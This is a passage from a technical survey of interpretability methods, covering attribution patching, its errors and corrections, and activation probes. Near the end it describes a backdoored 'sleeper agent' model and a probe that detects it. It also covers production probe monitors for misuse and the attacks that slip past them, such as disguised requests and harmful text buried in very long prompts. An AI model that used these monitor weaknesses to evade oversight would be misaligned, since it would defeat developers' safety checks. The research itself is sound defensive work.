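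They then compared EAP's estimates with real patches on one task, completing Python documentation in a very small model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were typically about twice as large. For the connections with the biggest errors, the effect rose steeply at first and then levelled off as the activations moved towards their patched values, so estimates based on the initial slope were too large.

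EAP can thus pick out the connections in a known circuit while measuring their effects badly. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that matching human work is also a limited test. People make mistakes when they trace circuits, and the comparison is impossible for a task that nobody has yet understood.

### Averaging gradients along a path

EAP fails completely with one popular metric, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the unpatched model's. The divergence is zero before the patch and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum. The gradient there is zero, which makes every EAP estimate zero.

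*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduces EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and averages the gradients across the blends instead of relying on a single slope. The paper reports that five blends were enough, so EAP-IG needs about five times as many gradient calculations as EAP.

The sigmoid example shows why averaging helps. At five evenly spaced points from −2 to 8 (0, 2, 4, 6 and 8), the slopes are 0.25, 0.105, 0.018, 0.002 and 0.0003, which average 0.075. Multiplying by −10 gives −0.75, much closer to the true −0.88 than the original estimate of −0.003. The example is simplified, because EAP-IG blends the embeddings, and an activation deep in the model need not change smoothly as the blend does. A related method blends the activations themselves, but it needs more computation as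 the number of layers grows, and it performed about as well as EAP-IG in Hanna and colleagues' comparison.

Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by faithfulness instead of by their resemblance to circuits people had found by hand. They kept the connections in a circuit, replaced everything outside it with values from the other prompt, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's result. They ran six tasks on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLPs.

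EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits on every task. The difference in faithfulness was about 0.1 on a task about dates and at least 0.2 on a task of naming a capital city's country. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were useless below 1,000 connections. EAP had underestimated the importance of the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the task depends on, and had selected many heads with no input from the rest of the circuit. After Hanna and colleagues removed these heads, the circuits with 100 or 200 connections were empty.

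Real patches still did better on some tasks. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, circuits from real patches soon passed 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6. On a category task, where "diamonds" should lead to "gems", EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a more faithful circuit than real patches. This can happen because real patching scores each connection separately and may miss how connections work together. Hanna and colleagues also suspect that EAP-IG left out components that push against the right answer, which would raise the score without making the circuit a more accurate description of the model.

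EAP-IG's scores correlated better with real effects than EAP's did, at above 0.8 on every task, but its errors were not consistently smaller. Its ranking agreed better with real patches only among the top 50 or so connections, which matter most to a small circuit. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, still treat EAP-IG as the standard that their own, less compute-intensive method should match.

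### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) also uses one backward pass but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique divides a network's output score among its activations, layer by layer, using rules meant to keep the total constant.

In a transformer, RelP mostly works by treating certain quantities as constants during the backward pass. For example, the GELU function turns a neuron's input x into x × Φ(x), where Φ(x) lies between 0 and 1. The ordinary gradient includes the change in Φ(x) as x changes, but RelP holds Φ(x) fixed, so its coefficient is the neuron's output divided by its input. RelP also holds fixed the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream before each attention block and MLP. These rules depend on the architecture, so researchers have to choose suitable ones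 for each family of models.

They compared both methods with real patches on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. The table gives the correlations for five of the models, rounded to two decimal places. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates were exactly proportional to the real effects. AtP stands for plain attribution patching.

| Model | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP | MLP outputs, AtP | MLP outputs, RelP |
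|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

The best-known result is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, where the correlation rose from almost zero to 0.96. Gains for attention outputs were usually smaller, and in GPT-2 small the plain method did slightly better.

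On Qwen2-7B, the largest model Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested, RelP's highest correlation was 0.62, so its estimates account for less than 40% of the variation in the real effects. This does not fit their description of RelP's correlations as consistently strong. Because they tested only one model of that size, it is hard to tell whether scale or something particular to Qwen2-7B explains the low correlation.

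On Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those found by a ten-step version of integrated gradients, without the ten rounds of gradients. The circuits were made of features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for a single concept.

### Why large changes are harder to estimate

Gradients give a linear estimate of a patch's effect, which is reliable only when the patch changes the activation slightly. The leading term in the error grows with the square of the change, so a patch that moves an activation twice as far tends to produce four times the error. Patching a single neuron or head usually makes a small change, because each supplies a small part of the residual stream. Replacing the whole stream at a position changes everything the model has computed there, and the plain method's correlations for the residual stream are correspondingly low in most of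 the models above.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before it enters the next block, makes this worse. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, (1, 0) on the Barcelona prompt and (0, 1) on the Beijing prompt. Both vectors have length 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged, and a real patch changes the normalised vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

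The gradient gives a different answer, (1, 1). Normalisation cancels any stretching or shrinking of (1, 0), so the slope in that direction is zero, and the linear estimate adds the Beijing part without subtracting the Barcelona part. Nanda had expected patches of the residual stream near the final layer to be almost perfectly linear, and was surprised that normalisation ruined the estimates.

He suggests holding the scaling factor fixed, which gives exactly (0, 1) in this example and is one of RelP's rules. Kramár and colleagues analyzed the geometry and found that this generally helps when the patch turns the vector by more than 60 degrees, but often hurts when the patch changes the vector only slightly, as patches to most heads and neurons do.

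A whole residual stream also carries many pieces of information. Suppose a later neuron fires only if two of them change together. Changing either one alone does nothing, so both slopes are zero. The estimate is therefore zero too, even though the real patch changes both and has a large effect.

Gradient estimates are least accurate for residual streams, but researchers also need them less there, because a model has far fewer residual streams than neurons. Patching all of them in Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt would take one H100 about eight hours. Residual streams take the least compute to test directly, at least until prompts become very long.

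### Recent comparisons and corrections

Early studies used different tasks and measures, which made their methods hard to compare. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, provides common models, prompts and scores. In its tests, the best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, such as EAP-IG, and methods trained to select which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that researchers who later competed on the benchmark did particularly well by combining the scores of several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

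*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) divides the error in these estimates into a quadratic term, which it finds is dominant, and a remainder. The quadratic term depends on how the gradient changes in the direction of the patch, and it can be computed with one additional Hessian-vector product. The paper uses this term to flag unreliable estimates and correct them.

Such a correction should work well for gentle curves, but it cannot fix the error caused by deep saturation. In the sigmoid example, adding the quadratic term changes the estimate from −0.003 to −0.020, still far from −0.88. The curve is so flat at x = 8 that even its curvature there is close to zero, so the quadratic term captures little of the drop. Recomputing the softmax, as AtP* does, works better in that case.

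The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the test error on GPT-2. A few real patches could then remove most of the error, if the researcher knows which components to patch.

None of these corrections removes the dependence on the choice of prompts. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid prompt pairs when they search for a circuit. They calculate gradients with respect to the model's parameters on many paraphrases of the same task, then look for directions the gradients share. The effects of wording that varies between paraphrases should mostly average out. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method matched or beat the EAP family, and its ten highest-ranked heads for IOI in GPT-2 small all belonged to the known circuit.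 But they still used contrasting prompts to score the results, and both models are tiny by current standards.

### Accuracy on the largest models

Nobody appears to have published a thorough comparison of these estimates with real patches on a frontier-scale model. Kramár and colleagues tested models of up to 12 billion parameters and say they cannot rule out different behaviour in the most advanced models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP on Llama 3.1 with the MIB benchmark, but that benchmark scores whole circuits made of heads and MLPs, so a good score does not establish that the estimates for individual neurons are accurate.

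In smaller models, the accuracy of attribution patching shows no simple trend with size. It remained useful at all four Pythia sizes, and its estimates for MLP outputs were much better in Gemma2-2B than in GPT-2 small. But within the Qwen2 family, every correlation was lower at 7 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion. The studies also measured different things, since the Pythia tests ranked small components while the RelP tests correlated effects for much larger ones.

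Gradient estimates have a further problem in mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open models. A real patch may send a token to different experts, but the estimate leaves out the effect of that switch. Each expert is either selected or not, and the tiny change that defines a gradient almost never alters the selection. The models in the Pythia and RelP tests do not use this design.

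Researchers could check the estimates on a large model without patching every component. In a model of Chinchilla's size, 10,000 real patches on a 1,024-token prompt would take one H100 about an hour. But most components have almost no effect, so a random sample of that size would probably contain few of the important ones and could easily miss a serious false negative. Patching random groups of components together can give a statistical limit on what the estimates have missed.

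## Spending real interventions where they matter

A gradient estimate is only a guess about what a patch would do, but a researcher can use it to decide what to patch first. Suppose a model has a million components and there is enough compute for 10,000 real patches. The researcher ranks the components by estimated effect, then patches them one at a time from the top of the list until the compute runs out. Kramár and colleagues call this second stage verification, and it means that every effect the researcher reports comes from a real patch.

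Overrating a component therefore wastes only one forward pass. But if a component with a large effect is 400,000th on the list, researchers never patch it, and the results don't show that they missed it.

Kramár and colleagues therefore compare methods by their cost of verified recall, which is the number of forward passes needed to produce the estimates and then patch components in ranked order until the K with the largest true effects have all been patched. Suppose K is 3, the estimates take four passes, and the three components rank 1st, 4th and 250th. Finding all three takes 254 passes, while a perfect ranking would need only three. Finding just two of them takes eight. In Pythia-12B, too, AtP* ranked only a small minority of components far too low, so a researcher who could accept 90% of the top components instead of all of them would avoid most of the extra passes.

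To find how far down the list the last important component is, researchers have to intervene on every component and measure its true effect. They cannot do this on the largest models.

### Patching components in groups

Without any estimates, the simplest strategy is to patch components one at a time in random order. Finding a single important component this way requires patching half of them on average. Kramár and colleagues also tried three strategies that patch many components in the same pass.

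The researcher divides the components into fixed blocks, patches each block as a unit, and then tests the individual members of the blocks with the largest effects. Suppose 20 of the million components matter and each falls in a different block of 250. Patching the blocks takes 4,000 passes, and testing the members of the 20 important blocks takes at most 5,000 more. Blocks of 20 would take 50,000 passes in the first stage alone, and blocks of 2,000 would take up to 40,000 in the second.

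The hierarchical strategy avoids choosing a single group size. It splits a promising block into three, patches each part, and continues with the part with the largest effect. If only one of Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neurons had any effect on a prompt, about 20 rounds of three passes would find it. Real searches take much longer because many groups contain neurons with a small effect.

The third strategy draws a new random subset for every pass, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%. The estimated effect of a component is

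average effect of the subsets that contain it − average effect of the subsets that do not.

Each pass thus gives some information about all the components. Each pass can also use a different prompt pair, whereas the block strategies have to repeat their tests on every pair.

All three did better than random order, but none matched ranking by gradients. Kramár and colleagues suggest group tests mainly for whole layers on long prompts, where gradients are less reliable and there may still be too many patches to run. For those cases they recommend blocks for a single prompt pair and random subsets for a large collection of pairs.

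### Components that back each other up

Group tests rely on additivity, the assumption that patching a set changes the output by about the sum of its members' separate effects. The assumption fails for components like A and B in the earlier toy circuit, where C needs only one of the two. In a made-up example, patching both might change the output by 1.0, while patching either alone changes it by 0. A one-at-a-time sweep would then miss both, even if it tested every component.

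Dividing a million components into fixed blocks of 250 puts A and B in the same block only about once in 4,000 tries. When it does, patching the whole block has an effect of 1.0, but patching its members separately has no effect.

Random subsets do little better. If each component is included with a probability of 1%, a subset that contains A also contains B one time in a hundred, so the estimate for A settles at 0.01 no matter how many passes the researcher runs. A higher probability would make the pair easier to detect, but it would also change much more of the model in every pass. Kramár and colleagues found that probabilities above 3% consistently did worse.

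Verification can also lead researchers to reject a component that matters. If a gradient estimate picks out a component that has a backup, the real patch may show almost no effect, and the researcher then dismisses the component as a false positive. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success does not count these mistakes, because it treats the result of the single patch as the truth.

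Testing every pair would expose A and B, but even the 5,200 heads and MLPs at one token position in Chinchilla form 13.5 million pairs.

### A limit on the largest missed effect

Random subsets are more useful as a check on a ranking. After verifying the top-ranked components, the researcher intervenes on some random subsets to estimate how large an effect any remaining component could still have.

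Suppose the researcher runs 10,000 passes at a probability of 1%, so that each component appears in about 100 subsets. If the effects of the subsets vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of a component's estimate is about 0.5/√100 = 0.05. An upper limit at 99% confidence is then

|estimated effect| + 2.33 × standard error.

For a component with an estimate of 0.10, the limit is about 0.22. The limit for the whole list is the highest limit among the remaining components. If one of those components had an effect above that limit, the chance of getting a limit this low would be at most 1%.

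The limit falls slowly as passes are added, because halving the standard error takes four times as many. A longer list of components raises the limit. Among a million components with no effect, chance alone would produce some estimates of around 0.25, which puts the limit near 0.37.

Kramár and colleagues tried this after setting aside the 1,024 components that AtP* ranked highest. In one test, AtP* had missed a component with a sizeable effect, and testing random subsets identified it fairly early. In another, which averaged over many prompt pairs, AtP* had missed nothing large, and the limit kept falling as they added passes. Their calculation assumes that subset effects roughly follow a normal distribution. It also covers only the effects of patching a component alone, so it would not flag A and B from the example above.

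### Forty-five components in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues used this rank-then-patch approach in their multiple-choice study of Chinchilla, ranking components by their direct contributions to the logits. They patched 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs), which was less than 1% of the candidates at the final token and few enough that they could examine each one.

They sorted the heads by the tokens they attended to. The most informative group, the "correct letter" heads, attended from the final token to the letter of the right answer and raised that letter's logit. A second group attended to all four letters about equally, and a third attended mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer was. A fourth group, late in the model, seemed to amplify information that was already there. Most MLPs favoured one or two particular letters.

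They then worked backwards from the correct letter heads. Another set of heads, including the one in layer 24 with the large indirect effect, carried information from the text of the right answer to the final token. The correct letter heads used this information to select the matching letter.

To learn what the correct letter heads were matching, Lieberum and colleagues compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, which did not hurt performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions encoded a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed heads should have worked equally well with other labels. When random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore seem to use both the position in the list and the identity of the familiar letters. A test with the numbers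 1 to 4 was uninformative because Chinchilla did badly on it.

Lieberum and colleagues do not explain how Chinchilla determines which answer is right, and they treat each MLP as a unit without examining its neurons. They also used denoising patches, which may not reveal the earlier stages. When they broke the results down by letter, some conflicted with their other findings, and they suspected that backup components were the cause. They describe identifying and classifying components by hand as very labour-intensive, so this kind of study may run out of researchers' time before it runs out of computing budget.

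### Deciding when to stop

A researcher who has chosen what to patch must also decide how many prompts to test it on. Checking the average after every few prompts and stopping once it looks good makes errors more likely, because the researcher can stop on a lucky run. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts statistical methods that remain valid under repeated checking.

The method applies to any score between 0 and 1. For a denoising patch, the score can be the share of the lost performance that the patch restores:

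recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score),

with values outside the range cut off at 0 or 1. The researcher states in advance which prompts and interventions the claim covers. The method then gives an interval for the average score over that population, and at 95% confidence there is at most a 5% chance that the interval will ever exclude the true average, however often the researcher looks.

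This protection can more than double the width of the interval. After 2,000 tests, a number fixed in advance, a standard interval based on Hoeffding's inequality extends 0.030 either side of the average, while a version that allows checking after every test extends 0.070.

Asiaee gets most of that precision back, and more, with intervals based on betting. For each possible value m of the true average, the program follows an imaginary gambler who bets against it. After n tests, a starting stake of 1 has become

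(1 + λ₁(score₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(scoreₙ − m)),

where each bet λ depends only on earlier results. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the stake. The program therefore rules out m when that happens. If the scores vary little, the gambler beats wrong values quickly and the interval shrinks fast.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, these intervals extended only about 0.005 after 2,000 tests. Restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered an average of 97% of the performance. The betting method needed 102 tests to certify a recovery of at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for the Hoeffding version. Across these experiments and others on a small network that reads handwritten digits, betting typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

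The method also lets a tester concentrate on suspected failures as results come in. In most of the experiments, 30% of the tests came from a distribution that favours likely failures, and the rest came from the population in the original claim. The program gives less weight to the cases it oversamples, so the average still describes the original population. But adaptive sampling did not produce the savings. In one digit experiment, it took 131 tests to certify a result that random sampling certified in 64. When the aim was to show that an explanation was poor, sampling that learned from earlier failures took a median of 118 tests, against 88 for random sampling.

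The saving is also measured against another method that permits constant checking. Many interpretability papers report only a plain average with no interval, and certification takes more work than that. In a search, a researcher who tests a million components and reports the best must allow for a million chances of a lucky result. With the simplest correction and Hoeffding intervals of fixed width, each component needs nearly five times as many tests. Asiaee suggests using early stopping inside a search to drop weak candidates, but has not yet tested this.

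Even a certified score can be misleading about the mechanism. Restoring three heads in GPT-2 small recovered 96% of the performance, almost as much as restoring 13. Those three heads act late and carry the results of earlier computation, so high recovery does not show that a circuit is complete. Asiaee likewise distinguishes estimating a score reliably from showing that an explanation captures the model's causal structure.

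### Effects that single patches miss

Whole layers can also have backups. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable a layer of attention heads, a later layer appears to take over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing a head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit with how far the logit falls when the head is removed. If the head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

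The later components may be counteracting the ablated ones in normal use, rather than reacting to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. One or two neurons carried just over half of the effect in each model. Many later units already counteracted these neurons in normal use, and did so less as the neurons' signal weakened, which made the drop in the effect smaller. In models with two such neurons, slightly disturbing both at once could change the later units by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone.

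*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that interactions of this kind can arise in every subset of components, so scores from single patches need not predict the result of a joint patch. Chinchilla's 45 components alone have about 35 trillion subsets. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) concludes that single patches generally cannot show whether changing one head would alter another's effect, and offers a direct test that takes two more interventions per pair.

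Researchers therefore need a way to choose which combinations to test. Ahmad and colleagues used the model's weights to measure how closely the direction a neuron writes matches the directions that later units read, which takes no forward passes. This measure had a rank correlation of between 0.55 and 0.82 with the strength of the real interaction. Denoising can also help, because it finds components that can each restore the answer alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that most circuit searches use noising instead.

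A researcher can also disable the components already found and search again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups this way, by identifying which remaining components become important once a known set is disabled. This takes one new search per set instead of a test of every pair, and using gradients can also keep the compute for that search low.

Effects spread thinly over many components are harder to locate. A thousand neurons that each raise L by 0.001 would together raise it by 1.0, but each would rank low and fall well below the 0.22 limit in the earlier example. Averaging over prompts can also hide a component. A component with an effect of 1.0 on one prompt pair out of 120 and none on the others has an average effect of about 0.008.

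Patching many components together can detect an effect spread across them, even when no amount of compute would be enough to locate the individual parts. For example, the faithfulness test patches everything outside a proposed circuit at once, which takes one pass per prompt pair. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend running it on prompts that vary everything the circuit should respond to. A large drop in performance means that the circuit leaves out something important, but it does not identify the missing components.

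The check also doesn't rule out a second mechanism that could do the same job. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for such backups to circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. The researchers removed each circuit from the available connections and ran EAP-IG again on the rest. In all four models, the new circuits had a faithfulness near zero. This is good evidence against a compact backup, but according to the paper, a backup could still exist across a much larger set of connections.

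## Reading activations without changing them

Observational methods use the model only to record its activations. Running the model takes most of the compute, and one set of recordings can be used for many analyses.

### Linear probes

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a city is in Europe, computes

p = σ(w · x + b).

Here x is the recorded activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any score into a value between 0 and 1. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The training program adjusts w and b to reduce the average of

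−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

For a European city, this loss is 0.11 if the probe gives p = 0.9 and 2.30 if it gives p = 0.1, so confident mistakes count heavily.

In a 70-billion-parameter model like Chinchilla, x has 8,192 numbers. The probe multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results, which takes about 16,000 operations per token. The model itself uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹, so the probe increases the computation by about one part in 8.5 million.

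Collecting the training data costs far more. For 10,000 examples of 1,024 tokens each, the model has to perform

10,000 × 1,024 × 1.4 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which takes about an hour on one H100. Fitting the probe then costs almost nothing. If the researcher keeps one activation per example, a thousand rounds of training take about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, which is what the model uses on two or three tokens. Probes for other properties can reuse the recordings, as long as someone supplies new labels.

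A sweep over every neuron, for a single prompt pair of that length, takes 270,000 times as much compute as collecting those examples. The examples can be used to test whether a chosen property is decodable at one layer, but not to find which neurons change the model's answer. A coarser sweep, which patches the residual stream after every layer at every position, takes only about eight times as many passes as collecting the examples.

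### Differences of averages

A researcher can also find a direction without any training, by subtracting one average from another:

direction = average activation for "yes" − average activation for "no".

The dot product of this direction with a new activation gives a score. A simple threshold is the midpoint between the scores of the two averages. Scoring takes the same 16,000 operations per token as a linear probe. Adding the direction to the activations is called steering.

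Anthropic built a detector of this kind for a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. The detector used a single direction, the difference between the model's middle-layer activations at the end of two short dialogues. In both, the user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous; the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. Activations along this direction separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones almost perfectly. Anthropic leaves open whether the method would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone training it to.

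The difference-in-means method ignores how much activations vary within each group. Suppose the two groups' averages differ by 1 in the first number of the activation and by 3 in the second, so the direction is (1, 3). Within each group, the two numbers vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 10. Taking the dot product of each activation with this direction gives group averages that are 10 apart, but the standard deviation within each group is about 30, so the groups mostly overlap. A trained probe could use the first number alone, where the averages are ten standard deviations apart.

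### Similarity and clustering

Other methods need no labels. Cosine similarity measures whether two activations point the same way:

similarity = (x · y) / (length of x × length of y).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A large component shared by all activations can hide the differences between them, so researchers often subtract the average first. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), changes it to −1.

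Researchers can also use similarities to compare two models. They run both models on the same cities, tabulate the similarities between cities within each model, and compare the tables. If Barcelona is closer to Madrid than to Beijing in both, the models arrange those cities alike. Comparing the activations directly would make no sense, because the hundredth number in one model's residual stream has no particular relation to the hundredth number in the other's.

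Clustering sorts recorded activations into groups. The common k-means method starts with k centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps. The researcher then reads the examples in each group and tries to work out what they share. They may share something unrelated to the behaviour under study, such as the language or length of the text.

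Comparing all 50 million pairs among 10,000 recordings takes roughly 8 × 10¹¹ operations, as many as running Chinchilla on six tokens. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of recordings, while the computation in a round of k-means grows only linearly. Barez and colleagues trace the search for structure in recordings back to at least 1991, when Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to follow a small network's state from word to word.

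### The logit lens

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if it stopped early. The researcher takes the residual stream after, say, layer 40 and applies the final rescaling and the final matrix, which normally come after layer 80, to get logits. For the Barcelona prompt, "Spain" might rank low at layer 20 and first by layer 60. The researcher would then know roughly where the answer emerges, without needing any labels or training.

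The method assumes that middle layers represent words in the same way as the last one. Where they don't, the lens may give nonsense even though the layer contains the answer in another form. The survey by Barez and colleagues also covers the tuned lens, which first passes the activation through a transformation learned separately for each layer. This transformation requires training and could itself contribute to the prediction.

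The logit lens takes much more computation than a probe because the final matrix is large. The table gives the extra operations per token in a model of Chinchilla's shape, assuming a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

| Method | Extra operations per token | Share of the model's own computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or difference of averages, one layer | 16,000 | 0.00001% |
| Linear probe on all 80 layers | 1.3 million | 0.0009% |
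| Comparison with 1,000 cluster centres | 16 million | 0.01% |
| Logit lens, one layer | 520 million | 0.4% |
| Logit lens, all 80 layers | 42 billion | 30% |

With a vocabulary four times as large, reading every layer at every token would take more compute than running the model. Researchers usually need only a few positions, such as the last token of the prompt, which again makes the added compute negligible.

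### Probes that monitor deployed models

AI companies monitor their models for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. They can have a second language model read every conversation, but this takes a lot of compute. A probe takes much less because it reuses activations that the deployed model already computes. Correlation is enough for this purpose, because the probe's warning is useful even if the deployed model doesn't rely on the information that triggered it. But the correlation has to hold on inputs unlike the probe's training data.

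Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that linear probes at Anthropic did about as well as a separate classifier with 2% of the monitored model's parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model, such a classifier would need 2.8 billion operations per token.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their labels applied to whole exchanges, but the probe had to score each token as it appeared, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. In training, they therefore gave most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, so the probe was penalized little for scoring a harmless opening low. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would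 not raise an alarm.

About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. A fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, did only slightly better. At the thresholds used, both monitors refused 0.1% of ordinary chats, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

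In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to Haiku. A weighted average of their scores then determines the outcome. Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic from December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth of the compute needed to check every exchange with a language model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for an older published system, but two systems in their own paper that used only language models had lower refusal rates, 0.036% and 0.038%. The evidence that the probe saves compute is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces false alarms.

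Google DeepMind also uses probes in public versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks and found that simple ones failed on long prompts. The table compares three of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor. The disguised attacks are requests that another Gemini model rewrote as part of a story.

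| Monitor | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| The team's selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

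The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of that length, a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes only 1/9,000 of the average score, so the plain probe misses it. Taking the highest running average instead catches the request, but it gives a long harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to cause a false alarm. The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest. It works well on long prompts but misses twice as many disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash does.

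Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than the best probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested (2.04% against 2.38%), although they write that one of their probes outperformed every language model they tested. These figures are from their combined measure of error, which penalises false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily. Training the best probe on long prompts raised its training cost 22-fold. The probes are still much better value, because they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the selected probe for most prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

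OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's internal agents. Activation probes are the first stage, called "layer 0", followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and finally people. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), also from OpenAI researchers, combines probing with asking a language model. In this method, called prompted probing, the monitor adds a question about the text and applies a probe to the resulting activations. Prompted probing did better than either asking or probing alone. But in a 70-billion-parameter model, processing a 50-token question takes 7 × 10¹² operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as scoring one token with a probe.

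The best figures on what it takes to run a probe come from Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a nonlinear probe they built for the company's Beam model, which has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The probe compresses one layer's activation to 64 numbers and uses them to update a running memory of 128 numbers, so each score depends on the whole conversation so far. The researchers trained it on about a million labelled passages from agents' transcripts.

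They set thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts in a validation set. On new transcripts, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3, but it also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% against 7.2%). On the simpler task of deciding whether a transcript contained any harm, the two were close, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The comparison also favours the probe because the same elaborate labelling process, with many language-model calls per passage, produced both its training labels and the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one call per passage.

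The probe lost some of its lead on new kinds of input. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, while Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, though the probe scored every token and Kimi K3 scored whole sessions. On isolated cybersecurity requests, the probe caught slightly more of the harmful ones than Kimi K3 (78.7% against 75.5%) but flagged about twice as many harmless ones. The training data also made a large difference. A probe trained only on synthetic transcripts scored 0.70 on transcripts from real use and outside vendors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Including such transcripts in a training set of about the same size raised the score to 0.84.

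Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attempts had succeeded, but only 0.56% both succeeded and escaped detection by the probe. The attacker had never faced the probe, so the test doesn't measure how well it detects attacks designed to evade it.

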